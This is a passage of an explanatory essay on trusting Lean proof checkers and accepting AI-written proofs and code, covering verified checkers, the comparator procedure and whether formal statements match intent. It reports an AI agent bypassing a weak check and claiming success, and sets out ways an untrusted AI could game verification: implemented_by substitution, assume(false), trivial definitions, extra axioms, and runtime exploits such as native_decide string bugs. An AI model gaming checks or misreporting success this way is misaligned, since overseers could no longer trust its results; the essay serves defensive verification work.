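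The claim that stored proofs lead to large kernels is weaker. Carneiro's Metamath Zero also reads stored proofs, but its verifier is tiny because its logic is simple. Lean's kernel is large because Lean's logic has recursive types built in, and Lean could store its proofs just as well if they weren't built in.

De Moura favors stored proofs mainly because a kernel that reads a finished proof as data can run in its own process, where the author's code cannot interfere with it. In an LCF-style system, the author's proof scripts run alongside the kernel, which is reasonable when the author is honest. De Moura also notes that the Collatz disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and concludes that independent checking still works if users keep both programs up to date.

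Paulson's best reply is probably his footnote recommending Candle as the "ultimate" choice for soundness. Candle's correctness proof covers any code users type in, so Candle protects its kernel without storing proofs.

A project can have both a smaller logic and several checkers, and Lean's developers are moving toward both. Under a plan called the Kernel Logic Renovation, Arthur Adjedj is changing the official kernel to make Lean's logic easier to implement, and is also writing simpler kernels. A simpler logic leaves less room for mistakes in every checker, so it reduces the failures they share, which adding more checkers cannot do.

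### A checker that justified every step

Using more checkers or a smaller logic does not prove that any particular checker is sound. For Breitner, "the real fix" was always a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. In July 2026 the obvious candidate was lean4lean, but after years of working on its verification, Carneiro had not finished the underlying theory. Breitner therefore tried a less ambitious checker, which would justify each step in a simpler logic but would not have a general correctness proof.

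The idea resembles translation validation. On 30 July Breitner asked Claude to take a copy of nanoda and add a small LCF-style prover for set theory. In this system every Lean expression e stands for a set, written here as set(e). Whenever the checker simplified e to e′, it also had to prove

set(e) = set(e′).

Whenever the checker decided that e had type t, it had to prove that set(e) was a member of set(t). If it finished without an error, the set-theory prover had confirmed every step of that particular proof, even if the rest of the checker had bugs.

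Set theory suited this purpose partly because it has only one kind of equality. Once the prover has shown that a = b, it can replace a with b anywhere. Lean lets two expressions replace each other freely only if its kernel can establish by computation that they are equal, not if a user has to prove it. The Collatz bug was in the kernel's handling of nested recursive types, which replaces a type with a simpler equivalent. This replacement is easier to justify when all equalities work the same way.

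After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but it was too slow. One reason was that for every step it had to build and pass around statements about sets, some of them very large.

The other reason was that set theory discards information that Lean's types provide. Take the function that adds 1 to a whole number x, applied to 2:

(x ↦ x + 1)(2).

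The checker tries to simplify this to 2 + 1. In set theory, a function is a set of pairs, here (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on, and applying it to 2 means looking up the pair that begins with 2. To justify the step, the prover must establish that the first part of the expression is a function and that 2 is one of its permitted inputs.

Lean's typing rules give the whole expression a type only if the first part is a function and the second part is a suitable input. Once a checker has established that the expression is well typed, it can infer both facts. In set theory, the prover may have established only that the result is a whole number, which is not enough to infer either. A lookup in something that is not a function still has to return some set, often the empty set. Set theorists usually define 0 as the empty set, so a meaningless expression can equal 0.

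Breitner's checker had to work out the types of both parts again before each such step. This extra work served only to build the set-theory proofs, and Breitner calls it the "certification tax". He abandoned the checker but kept one by-product, the tool that builds Lean's recursive types from five basic ones. It also produces ordinary Lean proofs that the types it builds obey the expected rules for computing, which could help anyone trying to verify a checker.

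### con-leche: proved once, in advance

Breitner's next checker, con-leche, avoids the extra work of certifying each run because its proof covers every possible run. Claude wrote the program in Lean and proved it consistent, and de Moura says Breitner supervised it heavily.

As De Moura states it, the theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the list of definitions, axioms and theorems that the checker has accepted so far. The model follows one that Carneiro worked out for Lean's type theory. It assigns a set to every type and a member of that set to every object of the type. A statement is also a type, so it becomes a set, with one member if the statement is true and none if it is false. A proof of the statement becomes a member of that set.

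This rules out a proof of False in three steps:

1. Suppose con-leche accepts an environment that contains a proof of False.
2. By the theorem, the environment has a model, and in that model the proof is a member of the set assigned to False.
3. The set assigned to False is empty, so it has no such member. This is a contradiction, so con-leche never accepts the environment.

The same reasoning applies to axioms. If a user adds the axiom that a ≥ b for all whole numbers a and b, the environment has no model, so con-leche cannot accept it. The theorem also rules out some consistent environments. In Carneiro's model, Lean's whole numbers are the ordinary whole numbers of set theory, so an accepted environment cannot, for example, contain a proof that a program stops if set theory shows that it runs forever.

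The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent, and Gödel's theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. The equiconsistency result that Bresolin and Mamino refined implies that covering all of Lean's logic requires an assumption at least as strong as the consistency of ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Set theorists have studied such cardinals for decades without finding a contradiction, so this assumption seems a much smaller risk than a programming mistake in a kernel.

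The verified checker is still fast. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

Like Jitawa's theorem, this one would hold even for a useless program, in this case a checker that rejected every proof, so the successful run on Mathlib is also needed as evidence.

### con-ron and lean4lean

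The con-leche theorem is about functions defined in Lean. Running them requires Lean's compiler and runtime, neither of which has such a proof. The string-handling bug behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was in this runtime. According to Trail of Bits, it occurred when a program tried to read one byte at an extremely large position in a string. Con-leche also depends on the runtime's library for very large numbers.

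In response, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron refines con-leche's checking algorithm. Con-ron relies on the Rust compiler and runtime, which de Moura thinks are very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's.

Running both con-leche and con-ron is a good use of diversity because they differ in the part that the proof doesn't cover. But if the theorem about con-leche were wrong, con-ron would have the same fault, so the two checkers are not independent in the sense of the formula above. The pair also gives less assurance about the running program than Candle, whose proof extends to the machine code.

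Carneiro wrote Lean4lean in Lean and followed the official kernel's C++ code closely, so proving it correct would also show that the official kernel's method is sound. In August 2026, its consistency proof did not yet cover recursive types. De Moura notes that anyone completing that part would have run into the Collatz bug. In October, de Moura expected the whole verification to finish within a few months. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that an AI had completed the underlying theory, but nobody had published it.

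### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Within weeks of de Moura's announcement, mathematicians used these checkers on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge released the AI-written proof on 20 November 2026 as a Lean library of 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read quickly. A day later, in the joint statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct.

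Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported file, which several checkers then accepted. The table combines Sutherland's first-day results with the joint statement.

| Checker | Language | Proof about the checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | none | accepted |
| nanoda | Rust | none | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | not yet published in full | accepted, with a higher step limit for five of 175,187 files |
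| con-leche | Lean | every accepted environment has a model | accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Rust | refines con-leche | accepted |

Con-leche was more than eight times as fast as nanoda, on fewer threads. But the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 had declined the proof because they did not support one of its recursive types. Sutherland stresses that this was not a rejection. The newest version of con-leche did support the type. Making a proved checker accept something new takes extra work, because its developers have to extend the proof as well.

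The other checkers would also have accepted the proof if it had exploited a contradiction in Lean's logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore singled out con-leche and con-ron, whose proof of correctness "relative to set theory" also covers the logic. This is particularly useful for a theorem about numbers, because most mathematicians already rely on set theory and few have studied Lean's type theory.

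### When an AI writes the checker and its proof

Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof that it is consistent. The official Lean kernel accepted that proof, but people had just found several soundness bugs in the kernel. This is another case of the self-trust gap. If the proof exploited an undiscovered kernel bug, the theorem could be false, and con-leche could have its own faults.

Milawa's fidelity claims tie each new checker to the first one, so a mistake in the first checker's rules would carry over to all the others. The con-leche theorem refers to set theory instead, so if its proof is valid, con-leche is free of the official kernel's bugs. People then have to trust the official kernel only about that one fixed proof, which they can examine for as long as they like, rather than about every new proof that an AI submits.

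The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as possibly malicious. Breitner's supervision makes deliberate trickery less likely, but supervising an AI's work does not necessarily mean reading every line. It is therefore sensible to treat the con-leche proof like any other from an untrusted author and recheck it with programs that do not depend on it, such as Nanoda. Checking the proof with con-leche itself would add little assurance, and checking it with con-ron would add hardly more, because con-ron's correctness depends on the same theorem.

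Tests can also provide evidence that does not depend on the old kernel. An exploit in the Lean Kernel Arena might expose a serious fault in con-leche, or a disagreement with another checker about a real proof might. De Moura therefore asks users to report any disagreements they find.

None of these checks would help if the theorem were too weak. Suppose the formal definition of "model" were so loose that every environment had one, including those with a proof of False. Claude could then prove the theorem honestly, and every sound checker would accept the proof, but con-leche might still accept anything. To rule this out, people have to read the definitions of "environment", "accepts" and "model", along with the assumption about set theory, but they can skip the proof. Carneiro had described the intended model of Lean's type theory before Claude wrote con-leche, so readers can compare the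 definitions with that description.

As Adjedj changes the official kernel, Breitner makes the same changes to con-leche and repairs its proof. A kernel can recheck the repaired proof automatically, but if a change affects the definitions in the theorem, someone has to read them again.

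## Accepting code and proofs from an AI that is not trusted

A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, but a valid proof may prove the wrong statement. An AI could prove an easier theorem under the same name, add a convenient axiom, or submit a file that alters the checker when someone compiles it. Lean's developers have therefore built a procedure around the checker in which the person who wants the result controls everything except the code and the proof.

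### Proof-carrying code

The idea goes back to George Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*. Necula wanted a computer to be able to run machine code from a stranger safely, such as a network filter that runs inside an operating-system kernel. The method has four steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may only use its own memory.
2. The producer sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
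3. The receiver computes a formula from the program. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof is a valid proof of that formula.

The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program or how they found the proof. If someone alters the program on the way, the formula changes and the proof will normally fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program is safe too. CompCert's proved checkers treat proposals from unproved code in much the same way.

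Necula's receiver could use one short policy for every program. Someone who asks an AI for a correct sorting function or bank ledger needs a new statement for each program, and the procedure has to protect that statement as well.

### Checks designed for honest authors

When Lean accepts a theorem, the editor shows two blue ticks next to it, even if the theorem relies on an earlier one whose proof is only "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The command "#print axioms" reveals the gap, because Lean treats a missing proof as an axiom. For a complete proof, the command normally lists at most three standard axioms. The first makes equivalent statements equal, the second lets a proof pick a member of any non-empty type, and the third concerns treating equivalent objects as equal.

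An author's metaprograms can still use low-level functions to add a theorem that the kernel never checked. The tool lean4checker catches this by replaying the stored proofs through the kernel. But it does not validate the format of Lean's compiled files, so an attacker could give it a malformed one. Compiling a Lean file also runs its metaprograms, so the author's code has already run on the user's machine before lean4checker starts. The Lean Language Reference warns that if a determined attacker has compromised the system in this way, no later check is meaningful.

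AI agents sometimes cheat when a check is weak. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes using coding agents to write and prove security software in Ada/SPARK, reports that one agent bypassed a weak check and then claimed success. The final check should therefore run where the agent cannot change it.

### The procedure, step by step

The Lean FRO developed comparator to judge AI-written proofs in a series of mathematics competitions. *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, Reservoir, describes how it works. Suppose someone wants an AI to write the function max(a, b) from earlier, which returns the larger of two whole numbers, and to prove it correct.

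**Fixing the statement.** To stop the AI from choosing an easier task, the person writes a "challenge" file. The file declares that max takes two whole numbers and returns one, but leaves the code blank. It also states a theorem and leaves the proof blank: for all a and b, max(a, b) is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. A configuration file names the theorem, the blank definition and the permitted axioms. The person must also control the libraries that the challenge imports and the project's build settings. In a benchmark hosted by Reservoir, solvers may edit the submission and its helper files, but not the challenge, the configuration or the build settings.

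An AI could draft the challenge, but a person would have to review it. In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and Aggarwal, 2026), the best model wrote a faithful specification in 77.8% of 581 tasks.

Comparator compiles the AI's file inside a sandbox called landrun. During compilation, the file's code can read the whole file system but can write to little besides the project's build directory, so it can't delete the user's files or tamper with the checker. If the user compiles the file outside the sandbox first, its code could rewrite the challenge, and every later check would succeed for the wrong theorem.

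The sandbox and the operating system are part of the trusted base. Comparator's developers recommend a command with a setting that blocks a known vulnerability in landrun. They expect Linux 7.1 to fix the vulnerability.

**Exporting the proof.** A separate program turns the compiled definitions and proofs into plain data, and none of the AI's code runs after that. Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files directly because Lean maps them into memory and follows the pointers they contain, so a malformed file could compromise the program that loads it.

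**Comparing the statements.** Comparator checks that the AI's theorem and every definition it depends on match those in the challenge. Suppose the AI redefined "≥" to hold between any two numbers. The theorem would look the same, but comparator would reject it because the definitions of "≥" differ.

Comparator then rejects the proof if it uses any axiom not on the permitted list. This catches missing proofs and false axioms, such as the earlier example that a ≥ b for all a and b.

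**Replaying the proof.** Finally, Lean's kernel rechecks everything in the exported data, and users can add nanoda as a second checker. This catches invalid steps, including any invalid theorem that a metaprogram added without a kernel check during the build. Comparator runs the official kernel inside its own process. Its developers reason that a malicious proof could at worst make the kernel accept it at this point, and that running the kernel in a separate process would not prevent this.

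A bogus proof would still get through if it exploited a bug in every checker used. Lean's release notes describe one that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted, though lean4lean probably does not have the bug. Another bug was in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow and use the resulting corruption to prove False.

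If every step succeeds, the AI has proved the theorem in the challenge from the permitted axioms, unless one of the components above is faulty. The newer `lake check` command covers the export and replay steps for a whole project, but de Moura's description does not mention comparing theorems with a trusted file. It is therefore better suited to rechecking a project whose statements people already trust than to judging an AI's answer to a challenge. Users can turn off its sandbox only with the `--inadvisably-no-sandbox` option.

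### When the AI supplies the program as well

Challenges that leave a definition blank for the AI to fill in give it another way to cheat. In an example from Reservoir, a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The AI has to fill in a statement S and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to S. The challenge's author wants S to be "true" or "false", but the AI can define S as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this answer, so its developers say that someone or something else must always check how an AI has filled in a blank definition.

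This trick doesn't work for max, because only one mathematical function meets all three conditions. But the program that runs may not compute that function. Lean has an attribute, "implemented_by", that tells the compiler to run a different function in place of the one in the logic. Library authors use it to make programs faster. An AI could misuse it as follows:

1. Define max(a, b) as "some number that meets the three conditions", using the standard axiom that lets a proof pick a member of a non-empty type.
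2. Prove that such a number always exists. The theorem in the challenge follows immediately.
3. Use "implemented_by" to make the compiler run a function that always returns 0.

The proof is valid and uses only permitted axioms, but the compiled program returns 0 for every input. No check on Comparator's published list would catch the substitution, because the theorem is about the function in the logic rather than the compiled code.

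*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) guards against this trick in a benchmark where AI agents write whole software projects and prove them correct. The grader copies only the parts that the agent may edit into a fresh copy of the project, and rejects any unapproved axioms. A set of rules and a language model then look for definitions that make a proof trivial or let the code that runs differ from the function used in the proof.

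SafeVerify, another tool for checking submitted Lean proofs, rejects functions marked "partial" or "unsafe", partly because they might run forever. According to Reservoir, it does not check for the "implemented_by" attribute, which is hard to detect in compiled files, so users may want to search the source code for it. A text search could still miss the attribute if a metaprogram adds it during the build, so when an AI is writing code that people will run, it is safer to also ban metaprograms from the submission.

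### Proofs that rely on compiled code

Some proofs need a long calculation, such as checking every entry in a large table. The kernel can do this, but slowly. Lean's "native_decide" tactic instead compiles the calculation, runs it and adds the result as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without repeating the work. The trusted base then includes Lean's compiler and runtime, as well as any faster code the compiler substitutes for a function's definition.

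The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 shows what can go wrong. When asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition of Lean's string-extraction function returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. If the original is "a truly marvelous proof", a contradiction follows:

1. The extracted string is empty, according to the logical definition.
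2. The extracted string is "a truly marvelous proof", according to native_decide.
3. An empty string therefore equals a non-empty one.

Any statement follows from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report. Making the compiled function agree with its definition took five days.

The blue ticks appeared next to the false theorem, but the trick was visible in its list of axioms, which included the three standard ones and a fourth whose name contained "native_decide". Comparator would have rejected the proof if its list of permitted axioms contained only the standard three. Until version 4.28, every native_decide calculation relied on one general axiom that the compiler is correct. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reviewer can see which results the proof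 takes from compiled code.

Banning native evaluation makes some software proofs harder, because bv_decide, a widely used tactic for reasoning about fixed-size binary numbers, depends on it. The Lean Language Reference treats such uses as generally trustworthy because the tactic's code is fixed and not malicious. But an untrusted AI can call native evaluation directly on code it chose, and checkers without access to Lean's compiler cannot confirm the results. A cautious receiver should therefore ban native evaluation by default and examine each exception separately.

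### Trusting a solver: Dafny and Verus

Dafny and Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, turn the code and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, usually Z3. For max, the solver searches for values of a and b that would break one of the three conditions. If it establishes that there are none, the program passes, normally without the tool producing a proof for a small kernel to check.

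| | Lean | Dafny | Verus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What accepts the proof | a proof kernel | the translation into formulas, and the solver | the translation into formulas, and the solver |
| Can another checker replay the proof? | yes | not normally | not normally |
| How the source becomes a program | Lean's compiler | translation into a language such as C# or Rust, then that language's compiler | the Rust compiler |
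| Where unproved assumptions appear | the list of axioms | "assume" statements and external code | "assume" statements and external code |

A mistake in the translation or the solver could let a wrong program pass, and both are much larger than a typical proof kernel. Lean's advantage covers only the proof, because in all three systems, people who run the program normally have to trust a compiler that nobody has proved correct.

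The rest of the procedure also works for Dafny and Verus. A trusted file can fix the specification, and a sandbox can contain the build. Instead of checking a list of axioms, the receiver has to look for unproved assumptions in the code. In one Verus task from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), the placeholder for the missing code begins with "assume(false)". This tells the verifier to assume a contradiction, so any specification then holds. Before running the verifier, Bursuc and colleagues checked every answer for such shortcuts and for cheating strategies they had seen language models use during the experiments.

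### How often AI succeeds

Bursuc and colleagues coined the term "vericoding" for generating verified code from a formal specification. In September 2025, they reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The models usually had five attempts at each task and received the verifier's error messages after a failure. On the narrower task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, models' success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

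The differences between the languages are partly due to the solver that Dafny and Verus use, which finds many proof steps that a Lean user has to supply. The problems also differed, because more than half of the Lean tasks came from a collection that the researchers did not translate into Dafny or Verus.

Most of those tasks asked for a single function. Vero, released in August 2026, is much harder. It contains 43 Lean projects based on real software, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. One project is a small bank ledger, and one of its specifications is that a new account must have a balance of zero. An agent solves a project only if it proves every specification, because the code could have a bug that violates an unproved one.

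Ye and colleagues tested four model configurations. The best one solved 27 of the 43 projects (63%) when it had to write both the code and the proofs. Every configuration failed on ten of the projects, even when the agents received working code and had to write only the proofs. Many of the unsolved specifications described properties that several parts of a program had to maintain together. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of first proving general lemmas they could reuse.

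Being free to write the code helped agents on some projects and hurt them on others. They could replace a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. That is a good strategy, but a specification with no speed requirement would also allow a very slow program. On harder projects, agents often changed the code in ways that broke proofs they had already finished.

Because the checker rejects incomplete proofs, these failures don't make the accepted programs less trustworthy. The failures mainly affect how much proved software people can get from AI and how much it costs.

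### Thirteen million lines of proof

In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude tested the procedure on a very large scale by writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude agents worked in parallel for about eleven days. People wrote the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other Lean code and no mathematics. The proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines of code.

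The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which checked each theorem separately and assumed that the theorems its proof relied on were true. This check was not enough on its own, because two theorems whose proofs relied on each other could both pass without either having been proved. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, one agent warned that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

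Anthropic's team then recompiled every theorem outside the platform and built the whole proof as one Lean project. This ruled out circular arguments, because Lean accepts a theorem only after it has accepted everything the proof uses. The project used only the three standard axioms and also derived the version of Fermat's Last Theorem already stated in Mathlib. Comparator confirmed that the final statement matched a reference file and replayed the entire proof. Nanoda also accepted the proof, after small changes that made Nanoda faster without changing its rules for checking proofs.

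Checking the proof required unusual hardware. Xena's *FLT* (2026) recounts that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem at Imperial College London, tried to compile the code in a sandbox but soon ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. He compiled the proof there, ran comparator and found that "it checks out". This was a valuable outside check, but the machine belonged to the company whose model had written the proof, so someone who did not trust Anthropic at all would want to repeat the check on their own hardware.

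A full build took 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores. Buzzard found that the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, although it has only about five times as many lines. The way the agents divided the work may partly explain this. Ullrich (2026) counted 60,475 files in the project, with a median length of 63 lines, compared with 8,312 files and a median of 186 lines in Mathlib. According to Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere in the project.

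At the same speed per line, one of the proposed billion-line libraries would take about 18 days to build on that machine. Replaying a finished proof can be much faster. In the November checks of the Riemann hypothesis proof described earlier, nanoda and con-leche each replayed 17 million lines in under half an hour, on no more than 80 threads. Most of the computing time may therefore go into building the AI's files. The receiver can sometimes skip that step, because Comparator can start from files that the producer has already built, as long as the receiver obtains them without running the producer's code. The producer then does most of the computation, as in Necula's design, though the receiver still has to store and replay a very large proof.

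Updates add to the work. When the team moved the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repairs. Software changes far more often than a mathematical theorem, so a receiver may have to repeat the whole procedure many times. This is why the incremental checking that Lean's developers are working on matters for software.

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short: for positive whole numbers a, b and c, and any whole number n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that the intermediate theorems do not always match the published papers they are based on. Some cover only the special cases that the proof needs. People must therefore read these theorems carefully if they want to reuse them, but can ignore them if they only want to accept the final theorem.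 Software can seldom be specified so briefly. The projects in Vero average 63 specifications each, and a person relying on the result has to understand all of them.

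## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The procedure in the previous section shows that an AI has proved a particular formal statement. As Pollack pointed out, only people can judge whether that statement means what its author intended. A better checker does not help, because a checker can only compare one formal object with another, not with what the author had in mind.

Suppose someone doubts that a specification S matches what they want. To check this by machine, they must write what they want as a second formula, T. A proof assistant can then show that S and T are equivalent, but that doesn't show that T matches what they want.

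*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) locates the gap between a formal statement and what was meant in the labels that say what each formal symbol means. For the earlier function, the label might be "max is the larger of two numbers". The labels are in ordinary language, and the proof assistant does not use them. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) therefore takes sameness of meaning as a starting point without defining it, and treats any check that a computer can run as only an approximation of it.

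Written documents leave gaps too. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* describes writing a decompressor using only the public standard for DEFLATE, the compression format used in ZIP, gzip and PNG files, and finding cases that the standard does not settle. People may also want different things from the same software. De Moura points out that a specification for a voting system or a medical device encodes values, so someone has to decide what counts as correct.

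### A theorem that a useless program would satisfy

In early 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert zlib, a widely used C library for DEFLATE compression, to Lean. The result, lean-zip, has a machine-checked main theorem. Write compress(d, v) for the result of compressing data d at level v. In the version that de Moura published, the theorem is:

for every v and every d smaller than 1 GiB, decompress(compress(d, v)) succeeds and returns d.

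This is a valuable guarantee, because a compressor must not lose data and no test suite can try every file. But consider this pair of functions:

compress(d, v) = d
decompress(x) = success, with x as the output.

The pair satisfies the theorem for every file, with a one-line proof, but never makes a file smaller. A compressor that doubled the size of every file would also satisfy the theorem if the decompressor restored the original. A more likely fault is that the compressor and decompressor implement the same misreading of the DEFLATE standard. Their mistakes would cancel out and the theorem would hold, but no other program could read the compressed files.

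Requiring the output to be shorter than the input would not repair the specification. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits, but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, counting the empty one. A compressor that shortened every n-bit file would turn two of them into the same output, and no decompressor could recover both. A realistic requirement would limit how much a file may grow and name kinds of data that must shrink, such as long runs of the same byte.

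The more important omission is the format. Let Valid(x, d) mean that x is a compressed form of d according to the standard. A fuller specification would require that:

1. Valid(compress(d, v), d) holds for every d and v.
2. If Valid(x, d) holds, decompress(x) succeeds and returns d.
3. If Valid(x, d) holds for no d, decompress(x) reports an error.

The do-nothing pair fails the first requirement, because an ordinary file is not normally a valid compressed file. The second requirement covers files made by other programs, and the third covers damaged or malicious ones. The main theorem covers neither case, because it applies only to files that lean-zip's own compressor produced. The first two requirements imply the main theorem, so the fuller specification still guarantees it. However, people have to read the definition of Valid and compare it with the standard, including the cases that the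 standard leaves open.

None of these requirements limits time or memory, which matters because a small malicious file can expand to an enormous size. In a newer version of the theorem, given in slides from June (Lean, 2026), the caller chooses an output limit that replaces the 1 GiB bound. If d is no larger than the limit, compressing it and then decompressing it with that limit returns d. However, a decompressor that ignored the limit would also satisfy this theorem.

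De Moura also reports similar round-trip theorems for lean-zip's handling of raw DEFLATE data and gzip files. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, lists Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and the CRC32 checksum among the parts with proofs. The module that reads ZIP archives has no theorems. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, an unsigned guide whose theorem names resemble lean-zip's, builds its round-trip proof on a decoder that works on plain lists of bits. The guide is only weak evidence that lean-zip has such a decoder, which people could compare with the standard. Neither de Moura nor kirancodes quotes a theorem like the second or third requirement above.

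Lean-zip passed zlib's existing test suite, so it is certainly not the do-nothing pair. But the evidence that it follows the format seems to come largely from those tests, not from the theorem that people quote. The documentation of kim-em's *lean-zip* warns that streaming decompression, which handles data piece by piece, has no built-in output limit, so programs that process untrusted files have to track the output size themselves.

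An earlier project shows that the format can be specified formally. Senjak (2018) formalised the DEFLATE standard itself in Coq, tested the formalisation, and proved that a compression algorithm and the decompressor are inverses. Testing was necessary because nobody can prove that a formal specification matches a document written in English.

### Statements that differ from the announced result

Mathematicians who use AI-written proofs face the same problem. In the November 2026 post on what "checked in Lean" means, Xena gives this plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

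for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. A sound checker would reject any attempted proof, so people would discover this error as soon as they tried to prove the statement. An error that weakens a statement is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the Lean code for around 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena suspects that OpenAI released the papers before some of the formalisations were complete. The code may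 well be correct, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" could easily believe that a machine had checked the main result of all 290 papers.

A statement can also be too long to read easily. Mathlib does not yet define everything needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, so a proposed Lean version rests on more than 10,000 further lines. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement is in a file that imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the essential definitions. In November, Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases in the list.

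Xena considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. That is reasonable for this theorem, because if Axiom's system had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a proof would not reveal a definition that was too broad, since allowing extra groups into the list makes the theorem easier to prove. Software specifications can also be too broad. Lean-zip's theorem has a valid proof, but the same theorem could also be proved for the do-nothing pair.

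### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no AI can reliably translate ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Their example is an imaginary textbook that contains a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The textbook picks one, p, and makes these definitions:

- m is the smallest whole number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in whole numbers x₁, …, x₉.
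- r = 1/(m + 1).

It then remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the sentence makes sense only if m exists. A faithful translator should translate it if m exists and refuse if m does not. Three steps show that no program can always tell which to do:

1. For any program P, there is a polynomial p for which the equation above has a solution exactly when P halts on input n. This follows from work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a general method of deciding whether such equations have solutions.
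2. For that polynomial, m exists exactly when P runs forever on at least one input.
3. No program can decide this for every P, even with the help of a device that answers any question about whether a program halts on a given input. If P halts on every input, a search through the inputs never ends.

Bastounis and colleagues create arbitrarily hard problems by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of m. They summarise the result by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

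An AI that tries translations until Lean accepts one can make an error here that Lean doesn't detect. Suppose p(n, x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − n. The equation p = 0 has a solution for every n, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so m does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes m equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

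The mathematics is right but has limited practical reach. It rules out a translator that always answers correctly, with either a faithful translation or a refusal, but as Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge, a translator may also answer "I don't know". No program can decide whether an arbitrary program finishes, yet Milawa's users prove that each of their own functions does. In the same way, a translator can state "m exists" as a separate claim that needs a proof. If nobody can prove the claim, the gap is visible instead of hidden behind a default value. The argument also doesn't apply to lean-zip's theorem, where every term is well defined and the fault is that the statement requires too little.

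Bastounis and colleagues also compare a real paper with its Lean code. OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows that a solution can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first k derivatives using k + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem uses k + 5, so it is weaker. The paper later gives a bound on pressure, but the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

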